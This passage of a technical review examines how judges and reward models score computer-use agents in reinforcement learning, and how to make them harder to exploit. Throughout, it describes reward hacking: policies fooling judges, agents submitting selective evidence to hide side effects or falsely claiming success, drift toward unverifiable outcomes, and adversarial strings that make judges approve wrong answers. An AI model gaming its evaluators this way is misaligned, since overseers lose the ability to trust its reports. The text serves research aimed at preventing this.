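Scoring with and without screenshots is useful because a model that sees everything at once may fill in support for a claim that the agent had no basis for. The system also has rules for missing evidence. An agent that reports "no online booking available" passes if none of the pages show a booking option, but an agent fails if it names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions.

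Step 4 is a weak spot in the design because relevance depends on the rubric, which has no criterion about warranties. Step 4 should still keep the checkout page, which also shows whether the order went through, but it might drop an early page that shows a newsletter sign-up. The side-effect pass would then have to rely on the agent's actions alone.

### Few false positives, many rejected successes

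The results depend on which human labels the judge has to match:

| Labelled runs | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house, 140 runs | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Browserbase, 106 runs, annotators had seen the judge's reasoning | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Browserbase, annotators had not seen it | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Running on their usual models, the older judges approved 22% to 45% of the in-house failures, so the new judge's 1% is a big improvement. But Rosset and colleagues developed the judge by repeatedly testing it on the in-house runs, so the Browserbase figures are a better guide to new tasks. In the Browserbase runs, the judge approved about 7 failures and 12 successes, a precision of only 62%. The last row suggests it may also reject far more than 30% of successes, depending on how many of the annotators' changes were real corrections.

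Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design, and their own tests mostly support this. With GPT-4o, kappa on the in-house runs was 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge and 0.53 for the Universal Verifier. With o4-mini, it was 0.44 for WebJudge and 0.59 for the Universal Verifier. However, the GPT-4o version of the Universal Verifier still approved 36% of failures. Getting that rate near zero required both the design and GPT-5.2.

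A small model may need training to use a procedure like this well. In *SeekJudge* (2026), an untrained 8-billion-parameter model using the paper's evidence-seeking method found most successes but had low precision. On all three benchmarks tested, a trained 9-billion-parameter version had a higher F1 score than a competing judge based on GPT-5-mini.

If the judge's errors are random, rejecting successes slows training moderately. At the in-house error rates, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would start learning about three quarters as fast as with a perfect judge, compared with about 40% as fast for WebJudge on o4-mini. The slowdown grows as the policy improves, because there are more successes to reject. At a success rate of 80%, learning would be about half as fast as with a perfect judge.

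Part of the loss comes from groups that are wasted because they contain no approved attempt. At a 20% success rate, this would happen to about 29% of groups of eight, compared with 17% under a perfect judge. The rest of the loss comes from penalising successful attempts. If three of eight attempts succeed and the judge rejects one of them, that attempt's advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.58.

The rejections aren't entirely random, though. Rosset and colleagues had an AI coding agent look for improvements to the judge, and it found that the judge kept failing booking runs that correctly stopped before payment but didn't repeat the booking details in the final message. A policy would probably learn to write longer messages, which is harmless. The judge also failed runs for using approximate walking times or inferences from common knowledge. The policy may never earn a reward on any tasks that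 require these.

The coding agent's most effective fix was to show the rubric score to the model that gives the outcome verdict. If the score is 95% or more, the model must name a specific critical problem before it can fail the run. Kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 even when the prompts stayed the same, so it's hard to say how much any single fix helped.

Switching to a different judge model is a simpler way to trade one type of error for the other. With identical rubrics, GPT-5.2 approved none of the in-house failures and rejected 28% of the successes, while GPT-5.1 approved 12% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes. If a policy succeeds on 20 of 100 attempts, GPT-5.1 would approve about 17 successes and 10 failures, and GPT-5.2 would approve about 14 successes and few or no failures. GPT-5.2 looks safer in this case because a policy can learn to produce whatever those 10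 failures have in common.

Rosset and colleagues tested the judge only on fixed trajectories. All the labelled runs came from Fara-7B, which had not been trained against this judge, so the false-positive rate may not stay low once a policy is trained against the judge.

### Judges that open the app and look

Even a full set of screenshots can leave out evidence the judge needs, so Cui and colleagues let their judge use the computer after the agent has finished. The judge starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, because a weak agent's reasoning contains many errors. If this evidence isn't clear, the judge opens earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it runs commands or operates the computer itself.

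In one of their examples, an agent has to buy a book, and the judge checks the order page of the shopping app. The same check on the shoe order would reveal the warranty even if none of the agent's screenshots showed it. However, the judge stops as soon as the evidence looks clear, and an "order confirmed" page may look clear enough at the first stage.

The following error rates come from Cui and colleagues' published precision and recall on human-corrected labels. All three judges use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

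| Judge's evidence | Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs: false positives | False negatives | UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs: false positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final screenshot | 23% | 27% | 10% | 47% |
| All actions, last 15 screenshots | 24% | 11% | 11% | 23% |
| Screenshots and the computer | 11% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Giving the judge access to the computer reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a judge stricter usually doesn't. Most of the benefit came from letting the judge click through the interface. Measured against the benchmark's scripts, its accuracy on the Claude runs fell from 83.1% to 79.4% when it couldn't click, but only to 82.0% when it couldn't run shell commands or Python.

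Cui and colleagues also used the judge as a training reward. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small desktop agent, with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks, making 16 attempts at each. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. Training with the next-best judge, which also inspects the environment, raised it to 30.5%. The 3.8-point difference between the two judges is about 14 of 361 tasks, so some of it could be chance. The gain over the starting policy is much larger. This is the best evidence so far that a judge with environment access works as a reward.

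Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) set stricter rules for evidence in *VeriCUA*, a different system from the small trained judge of the same name by Wang, Lu and colleagues. Their judge explores the device before it writes a rubric. If the task is to save a note, for example, it first finds out where the app stores notes. The judge uses that folder as a place to look but doesn't make it a requirement, so the agent isn't penalised for using a different one.

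The judge must link every finding to a check that it ran. The agent's closing message counts only as a claim, and so does a screenshot taken before the action whose effect is in question. The judge needs one reading of something lasting, such as a file or database record, to confirm a requirement, and two separate checks that agree to refute it. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown, and the judge abstains if nothing else has failed.

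In one test, an agent had to record one video but recorded three. A judge that saw only the final screenshot approved the run, as did a checking script written by a model. The new judge read the phone's media store and rejected the run.

| Environment | False positives, final screenshot | False positives, *VeriCUA* | Runs on which *VeriCUA* abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AndroidWorld (phones) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
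| OSWorld (desktops) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

The AndroidWorld result is based on few errors, 3 wrong approvals compared with 6, but the other two environments have more runs and show the same pattern. The desktop rates are probably too high for both judges. Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of their judge's 28 supposed false positives on desktop tasks were real successes that the official script had rejected.

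Both kinds of judge must avoid changing what they inspect. On a live shopping site, for example, a judge that clicks "buy again" places another order. Sun and colleagues allow only a fixed list of read-only commands, which seems safer than Cui and colleagues' use of prompts and a second model to prevent harmful actions. The agent can also write files and records itself, so a note reading "order placed" doesn't prove that the order was placed, though a saved file is good proof when the task was to save that file.

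### What to do when the judge abstains

Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a verdict of failure when they calculate false-positive rates, which makes the rates lower than they would be if abstentions were excluded. The published AndroidWorld figures imply that the judge abstained on 4 successes and 9 failures. It approved 3 of the other 32 failures, or 9%, and those were its only wrong decisions.

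More evidence lets a judge abstain less often. When Sun and colleagues' judge could only look at the phone's interface, it decided 45% of the AndroidWorld runs. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82%, with the same number of false positives.

Neither obvious way of handling abstentions in training is ideal. Suppose that the judge approves two of eight attempts, rejects four and abstains on two:

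| Treatment of abstentions | Approved | Rejected | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out of the group | +1.41 | −0.71 | No update |

Giving a reward of 0 to every attempt the judge can't confirm penalises the ones that really succeeded. Leaving these attempts out of training avoids this, but then a failure that can't be checked is better for the policy than an obvious one. Over many updates, the policy might drift toward attempts whose outcome the judge can't determine.

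When the judge abstains, the reward should probably be 0 if the agent could have left evidence but didn't. If the judge's tools or the website broke, the attempt should probably be left out of training. A rising abstention rate during training is worth investigating. Sun and colleagues designed abstention partly to keep unsupported labels out of training data, but they didn't use their judge as a reward, so this advice hasn't been tested with it.

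When the judge has only a recording, it can't collect more evidence. Sun and colleagues' judge then falls back on a quick first impression, which happened on 23% of WebArena runs. Its advantage over a single call to the same model is also less convincing on recordings. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labelled recordings, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the single call. It led by 70.4% to 57.0% on the 284 hardest recordings, which implies that it did worse on the other 735 (about 94% compared with 99%). The hard recordings may have been hard mainly for single-call judges, in which case comparing methods on them favours any other kind of judge. A single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on the hard recordings and 89.7% overall.

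### Criteria that fit the task

A judge can have all the evidence it needs and still check the wrong thing. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to set the line length in a code editor to 50 but entered 50 in a related setting instead. Judges that looked only for the number approved the run.

Their method sorts each instruction into one of eight categories, such as deleting items or sending a message, and retrieves a rubric written in advance for that category. A model then adds at most two task-specific checks, each of which must come from an explicit phrase in the instruction. This limit helps prevent the invented requirements that Rosset and colleagues found in model-written rubrics. The combined criteria go to a prompted judge, though a trained reward model could presumably use them too.

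On 1,409 phone, desktop and web runs, the method averaged 86.7% accuracy across eight models, compared with 85.0% for a judge that read the same number of screenshots without such a rubric. The implied false-positive rate fell from about 15% to 13%. With one of the models, removing both parts of the rubric lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 81.5%, and removing either part alone lowered it by about two points.

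The method should help most with near-matches. For the shoe task, the two extra checks might be "size 42" and "under 80 dollars". They can't include "no warranty", because nothing in the instruction is about a warranty, so only a general rule in the category rubric could detect the side effect.

Xiong and colleagues also used the method as a GRPO reward to train an 8-billion-parameter phone agent. The agent's success rate on MobileWorld rose from 19.7% to 23.9%, compared with 23.1% when the reward came from the simplest competing judge. MobileWorld has 117 tasks, so the two results differ by a single task. The method may also have had a slight advantage, because Xiong and colleagues had used MobileWorld runs to develop the category rubrics. The experiment shows that the method works as a reward, but not that it works better than the simplest judge.

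### Agents that collect their own proof

The agent is often in the best position to gather evidence because it is still in the app when it finishes. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin et al., 2025) trained phone agents to do a task and then prove they had done it. The agent submits a short list of step numbers, and the judge sees only the actions and results from those steps, along with the final message. The agent can't rewrite the record of a step, so this evidence is more reliable than a summary written by the agent.

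The agent may also take extra steps just to produce proof. For example, after it clicks "Add extension" in a browser, the dialog disappears, but that doesn't show that the extension was installed. The agent can then open the toolbar and submit a screenshot of the new icon. This fixes a common problem where the judge rejects a successful run because no screenshot shows the result.

The judge gives a reward of 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the evidence proves success. Badly formatted output loses 1 point. A small penalty for the amount of evidence is meant to stop the agent from overwhelming the judge. By the end of training, agents submitted about 1.5 items per run.

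Four models first learned by imitation to collect evidence, then trained with this reward. On AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, reinforcement learning raised one model's success rate from 26.8% to 36.2%, but another's only from 30.2% to 30.4%. The other two gained about six and seven percentage points. A different judge scored these results from the full trajectories, so the gains probably don't come only from better-looking evidence. Cai and colleagues don't report how often the training judge was wrong.

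The risk is that the agent learns to choose flattering evidence. In the warranty run, it could submit two genuine items, the product page with the right size and price and the "order confirmed" page, and leave out the step where it accepted the warranty. The judge's instructions make this worse, because the judge must assume that anything not shown didn't happen. That rule is sensible for work the agent claims to have done, but it also means the judge won't penalize any side effect the agent leaves out. The penalty for extra evidence further discourages the agent from including the warranty step.

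The reward also gives the agent no reason to admit failure. An agent that admits failure and submits relevant evidence gets 0.2. If it falsely claims success with the same evidence, it gets 0.2 when the judge catches it and 1.0 when the judge doesn't. Giving a caught false claim less than an honest report of failure would fix this.

To catch side effects, the judge needs some evidence selected by something other than the agent. The judge could always see the final order, or a separate pass could read the whole list of actions. Either would reduce the savings, but the agent could no longer hide the warranty by leaving out a step.

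### What the extra evidence costs

| Method | Errors it mainly reduces | Cost per trajectory | Tested as a training reward? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosset and colleagues | Missed screenshots, false claims, visible side effects | About 65 model calls for 47 screenshots | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Missed or invisible changes, both ways | 15 to 17 judge steps, about 12 images | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | False claims, unsaved or invisible changes | 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds on a phone; 150,000 to 378,000 tokens for a recording | No |
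| Xiong and colleagues | Near-matches, broken conditions | 3 model calls, 19,000 tokens | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | Successes without visible proof | 3 short verdicts, plus the agent's extra steps | Yes |

Judge steps add up quickly in reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues' training run involved about 96,000 attempts, which would take roughly 1.4 million judge steps at 15 per attempt. The computer also has to stay in its final state until the judge finishes, so it can't start the next attempt.

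Part of a judge's work is looking up the same thing more than once. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a judge that groups related criteria, gathers the evidence for them together and then gives each criterion its own verdict. For example, it can look at a user's account data once for two criteria. Grouping matters for detailed rubrics, and the runs in the paper's tests had 26 criteria on average. Of the 2,586 criteria, 411 concerned how the agent worked. Many of those actions leave no trace in the final state, so the judge still needs the trajectory to check them.

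Another way to save is to use the expensive judge only on runs that a cheap one has approved. Suppose a policy succeeds on 20 of 100 attempts, and the cheap judge has the average error rates of Xiong and colleagues' method. It approves about 17 successes and 10 failures, so the expensive judge has to inspect 27 runs instead of 100. The expensive judge can reject many of those 10 failures, but it can't recover the three successes that the cheap judge rejected. Also inspecting a small random sample of the rejected runs would show whether those losses are growing.

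## Making the reward model harder to exploit

Developers can make a reward model harder to exploit by retraining it on the policy's recent attempts, by training it on failures that it wrongly approves, or by combining verdicts from several judges. The evidence for the first two methods comes from models that write single answers. Researchers have combined verdicts when training agents on multi-step computer tasks, but mainly by running one judge several times.

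### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

A reward model's false-positive rate can rise even if the model never changes, because the rate is an average over the failures the policy produces. Suppose the model approves 5% of ordinary failures and 90% of runs in which the agent buys the right shoes but adds an unwanted warranty. If warranty runs make up 2% of failures, the false-positive rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90%, or 6.7%. Training then reinforces the warranty runs and removes many of the ordinary failures. Once warranty runs make up 40% of failures, the rate is 39%.

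The policy also starts to produce trajectories unlike any in the reward model's training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a process reward model that became less accurate during reinforcement learning because its developers had trained it only once, before reinforcement learning began. They also describe a judge that, in a test outside reinforcement learning, rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A fixed judge like this would withhold rewards just as the policy began to solve harder tasks.

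### Updating the reward model at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained small language models on mathematics problems and updated the reward model at every training step. Their reward model reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. At each step, they train it on pairs of solutions to the same problem. The good solution is one that the policy has just written and a rule-based checker has accepted. To get the bad one, an assistant model rewrites the good solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong. The loss for each pair is

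$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{good}) - R(\text{bad})\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's raw score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the good solution scores 3 points higher.

In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions the checker approved were correct, so its approvals are a reliable source of good solutions. But it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, so its rejections would be unreliable as examples of bad ones.

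| Reward | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | Average accuracy, Llama 3.2 (1 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while accuracy on a test set collapsed. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

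The updates hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark. It stayed at about 89.7% throughout training, compared with 89.4% for the reward model that the policy exploited. A developer looking only at benchmark accuracy would have had little reason to prefer the updated model.

The updated model beat the checker by only half a point, and the method can't work without the checker. Tasks on live websites usually have no checker or reference answer. The bad solutions came from the assistant model, not from the policy's own exploits of the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on those exploits would work better. When the checker accepts none of the policy's solutions to a problem, the reward model learns nothing from that problem. This is worrying because policies are most likely to exploit a judge on problems they rarely solve.

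### Did WebRL update its reward model?

WebRL, which trained web agents in several phases on tasks of increasing difficulty, appears to apply this method to agents. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), WebRL trains its reward model on trajectories from the current policy, so the reward model is updated as the policy changes.

WebRL's results aren't evidence that retraining the reward model during a run works for agents, because Qi and colleagues describe training it only once. In each phase, they generate new tasks and update only the policy and the critic, a separate network that predicts how likely the agent is to succeed from a given state. The reward model's starting dataset was varied and included trajectories from WebRL's own agents, which probably helped.

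### Choosing and labelling new trajectories

The hard part of retraining an agent's reward model is getting labels. They could come from people, from scripts where they exist, or from a slower judge that inspects the computer. They shouldn't come from the reward model itself, because training on its own outputs would reinforce its mistakes.

Since labels are expensive, it makes sense to label mostly attempts that the reward model approved. Suppose the policy makes 1,000 attempts between updates and the reward model approves 300, including 60 failures. Labelling 100 of the 1,000 attempts at random would find about 6 of those failures. Labelling 100 of the approved attempts at random would find about 20, along with about 80 successes that also belong in the training data. The developer should label some rejected attempts too, so that the reward model can learn from the successes it wrongly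 rejected.

Impossible tasks are useful for retraining as well as audits because the right label is known in advance. The developer should pair each with a possible version of the same task, so that the model can't do well just by recognising the impossible ones. The tasks for retraining should also differ from those used in audits. Otherwise, a good audit result may only mean that the model has memorised the tasks.

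Hong and colleagues could update the reward model at every step because a program supplied the labels. With human labels, it is more realistic to retrain it whenever a regular audit finds that its false-positive rate on recent runs has passed a limit.

Each new version of the reward model should train on a mixture of old and new trajectories, and developers should test it on a fixed labelled set to check that it still scores older kinds of trajectories correctly. The same version should score all attempts in a GRPO group, since otherwise a difference in reward may come from the change of version rather than the agent's attempts. The training reward will probably jump or drop at each reward model update, so developers need a separate, fixed judge to tell whether the agent is improving.

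### Failures that the model approves

A hard negative is a failed trajectory that the current reward model scores highly. It teaches the model much more than an ordinary failure does. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the model's log-odds of success is $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of success and $y$ is the label. For a failure, $y$ is 0, so a failure scored at 0.95 produces a gradient 19 times as large as one scored at 0.05.

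The best hard negatives closely resemble successful runs. If the training data pairs a failed run in which the agent accepted a warranty with an otherwise identical successful run in which it declined, only the warranty can explain the different labels. If all the runs with an accepted warranty come from one shop, the reward model may instead learn to give low scores to any run from that shop.

A success mislabelled as a failure trains the reward model just as strongly in the wrong direction, and the search for hard negatives tends to collect these mislabelled runs. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs are real successes, and a script wrongly rejects one in seven of them (57 runs), about the rate Cui and colleagues found for desktop tasks. The script never approves a failure. The reward model approves 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. If the developer collects every run that the model approves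 and the script rejects, they get 60 real failures and about 46 successes. Only 6% of the script's labels are wrong overall, but 43% of these supposed hard negatives are mislabelled, so someone should check them before they go into the training data.

### Training a second policy to find weaknesses

A developer can also search for hard negatives deliberately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with a method called Adv-RM, which trains a second policy to fool the reward model. The policies in this experiment write answers to ordinary chat requests. For a request $x$ and a response $y$, the second policy's reward is

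$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from another reward model, and $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ for ordinary responses to the same request. The constant $C$ makes the reward lower in the second case than in the first. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second gets a reward of 21, while a response that scores 2 on both gets −18. Training therefore pushes the policy toward responses that score well on the first model but poorly on the second.

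The search succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases against three leading reward models of the time, meaning that the reward model gave a higher score to a response that human judges considered worse. One model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the request, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

To fix the weaknesses in their own reward models, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with a better ordinary response, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then repeated the search on the new model. After two rounds, it found no more such responses. Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one. In a test where another reward model supplied the true scores, the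 best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was stability.

The method needed about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The method also can't find a weakness that both reward models share, because it relies on the second model giving the response a low score.

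A reward model can still have weaknesses after a search fails to find any. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study in which researchers found short strings that made judges approve wrong answers, then trained the judges to reject them. During GRPO, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the training prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But a new search found other strings that made the retrained judges approve 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. The training protected the judges from the exploits that the policy found during GRPO, but a different policy or a longer run might find others.

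Both experiments used single answers. An adversarial web agent would have to complete a whole attempt to test each idea, preferably on a cloned website so that it doesn't place real orders. It might take less work to edit the records of successful runs, for example by adding a warranty to the cart and to every later page. The right label is then known in advance, though the reward model might learn to recognise the editing.

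### Averages, lowest scores and unanimous votes

If a developer scores a policy with several reward models and combines the scores sensibly, the policy can't rely on a weakness in just one of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Suppose three reward models each give a correct purchase 0.7, while a warranty run gets 0.99 from a model that it fools and 0.6 from the other two. Averaging the scores would rank the warranty run higher, at 0.73, but taking the lowest score would rank the correct purchase higher.

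| Combined reward | Correct purchase | Warranty run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average minus 2 × variance | 0.70 | 0.66 |

With the average, one model that badly overrates the warranty run is enough to make that run score higher. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the run. The third method subtracts a penalty for disagreement, and its result depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 × variance, for example, the warranty run would still score higher.

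These early ensembles could slow reward hacking but not prevent it, according to Bukharin and colleagues' summary of the work of Coste and colleagues, a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, and several others. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to quality for ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), while for adversarial responses the correlation was −0.70. Penalising every disagreement therefore adds noise to most rewards, so it may be better to act only on large disagreements. Ensembles also need extra memory and computation (*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024).

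With yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent of taking the lowest score is to require unanimity. Suppose each of three judges approves 20% of failures and 80% of successes. If their errors are independent, all three approve a failure only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of the time, but they also approve only $0.8^3 = 51\%$ of successes. If they always make the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge. For a case in between, suppose that the judges share a single verdict on 39% of runs and decide independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.39 between any two of them:

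| Rule | Independent: failures approved | Successes approved | Correlation of 0.39: failures approved | Successes approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 90% | 14% | 86% |
| All three | 0.8% | 51% | 8% | 62% |

When the judges are correlated, requiring all three to pass a run lets through about ten times as many failures as the calculation for independent judges predicts. About 94% of those failures come from the runs on which the judges share a verdict. If the shared mistakes have a common cause that the policy can trigger, such as a confident final message, the policy can learn to fool all three judges at once.

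Majority voting is better if the errors are random, because it reduces both kinds of error. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, the gap in advantage between a success and a failure would be 1.6 with majority voting by the correlated judges, 1.4 with unanimity, and 1.3 with one judge. Unanimity makes more sense when the main worry is a weakness that only one judge has.

### How independent are judges from different companies?

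*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models were. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Five judges are worth almost as much, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

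The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were right on only 90.9% of items.

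Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, so the correlation could be lower on tasks with clearer answers. But a separate test, in which judges chose the better of two responses, also gave about two effective votes. Kohli didn't test agent trajectories, where judges that all read the same screenshots have another reason to make the same mistakes. If no screenshot shows a file's size, for example, none of them can check it. Combining a judge that reads screenshots with one that queries the database is probably more useful than adding a third company's model.

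### Unanimous voting on computer tasks

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, tested voting in reinforcement learning for desktop and phone agents. They used one judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and asked it four times about each trajectory, with a setting that makes its answers vary. The agent earned a reward only if all four verdicts were "success". To compare judging methods, they checked each one against human labels and then used it to train a separate desktop agent:

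| Judging method | Precision | Successes approved | Trained agent's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict from screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| One verdict from screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Four unanimous verdicts from screenshots | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Gupta and Joshi's survey found no training studies of judges for long agent tasks, but this comparison is a partial exception. The agents improved as the judge's precision rose, even though it approved fewer successes, so Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because voting added 1.6 points on tasks from only three apps, and the starting agent's score on the full benchmark had a standard deviation of about one point between runs.

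Based on the published figures, voting removed about 40% of the wrong approvals and 17% of the correct ones. The share of successes approved fell from 61.7% to 51.1%, but it would have fallen to about 14% if the four verdicts had been independent. The judge mostly gave the same verdict each time, so the extra calls corrected its inconsistency but probably few of its systematic errors.

The full method raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks from 17.7% to 20.2%. Most of the gain came from the second stage, which trained the agent on the benchmark's own tasks, using the judge's verdicts as rewards. Before that stage, the success rate was 18.2%.

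The benchmark includes 30 impossible tasks, on which the agent should report failure. Judging from the published averages, its success rate on these fell from about 90% to 70%, although the training data also included impossible tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident. They also suggest that the judge knew too little about some programs to recognise an impossible request, a problem that asking the same judge four times wouldn't fix.

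## Limiting how far the policy can exploit the reward

A developer can also change how the policy learns from the judge's verdicts, without changing the judge itself. The oldest method is to limit how far training moves the policy from its starting point. More recent methods adjust the reward for the judge's known error rates, or use a second model to catch suspicious runs.

### True reward rises, then falls

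The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the KL divergence. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$, it is

$$D = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories $\tau$. It is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy produces trajectories that the starting policy rarely would. For example, if an agent accepts an unwanted warranty 10% of the time before training and always accepts it afterwards, that change alone adds $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3.

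Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true reward as this distance grows. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences between pairs of answers. They then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. The policies answered written requests and did no agent tasks. The true reward followed the curve

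$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model, and the starting policy's true reward is set to 0. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the true reward is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, with a true reward of about 1.36:

| $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
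| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |

The true reward has a broad peak. The policy keeps at least 90% of the maximum between $d = 2$ and $d = 4$, so stopping a little early or late reduces the true reward only slightly. Training for much longer can eliminate it entirely, and the proxy reward doesn't reveal this loss because it keeps rising.

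With a better reward model, the true reward peaks at a larger $d$. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for reward models of every size, and only $b$ changed. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to $d \approx 4.5$ and raises the best true reward to 1.79. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy didn't need a tighter limit.

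*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

More training data for the reward model allows the policy to move further, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true reward can improve by at most

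$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of them relevant to a given request. If $p$ is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 5.3 and 100,000 support about 7.6. Ten times as much data raises the maximum improvement by only about 20%.

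A law of this form closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The experiments involved selecting or reweighting the starting policy's answers, without reinforcement learning. The numbers shouldn't be applied to a reward model trained on success labels for long agent runs, though the slow growth may well carry over.

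### Penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty subtracts $\beta D$ from the reward, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked like early stopping and kept the policy closer to its starting point. At any given distance, it raised the proxy reward but not the true reward, so the gap between them grew. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a developer who audits often and saves checkpoints loses little by training without a penalty. A penalty is more useful when audits are rare.

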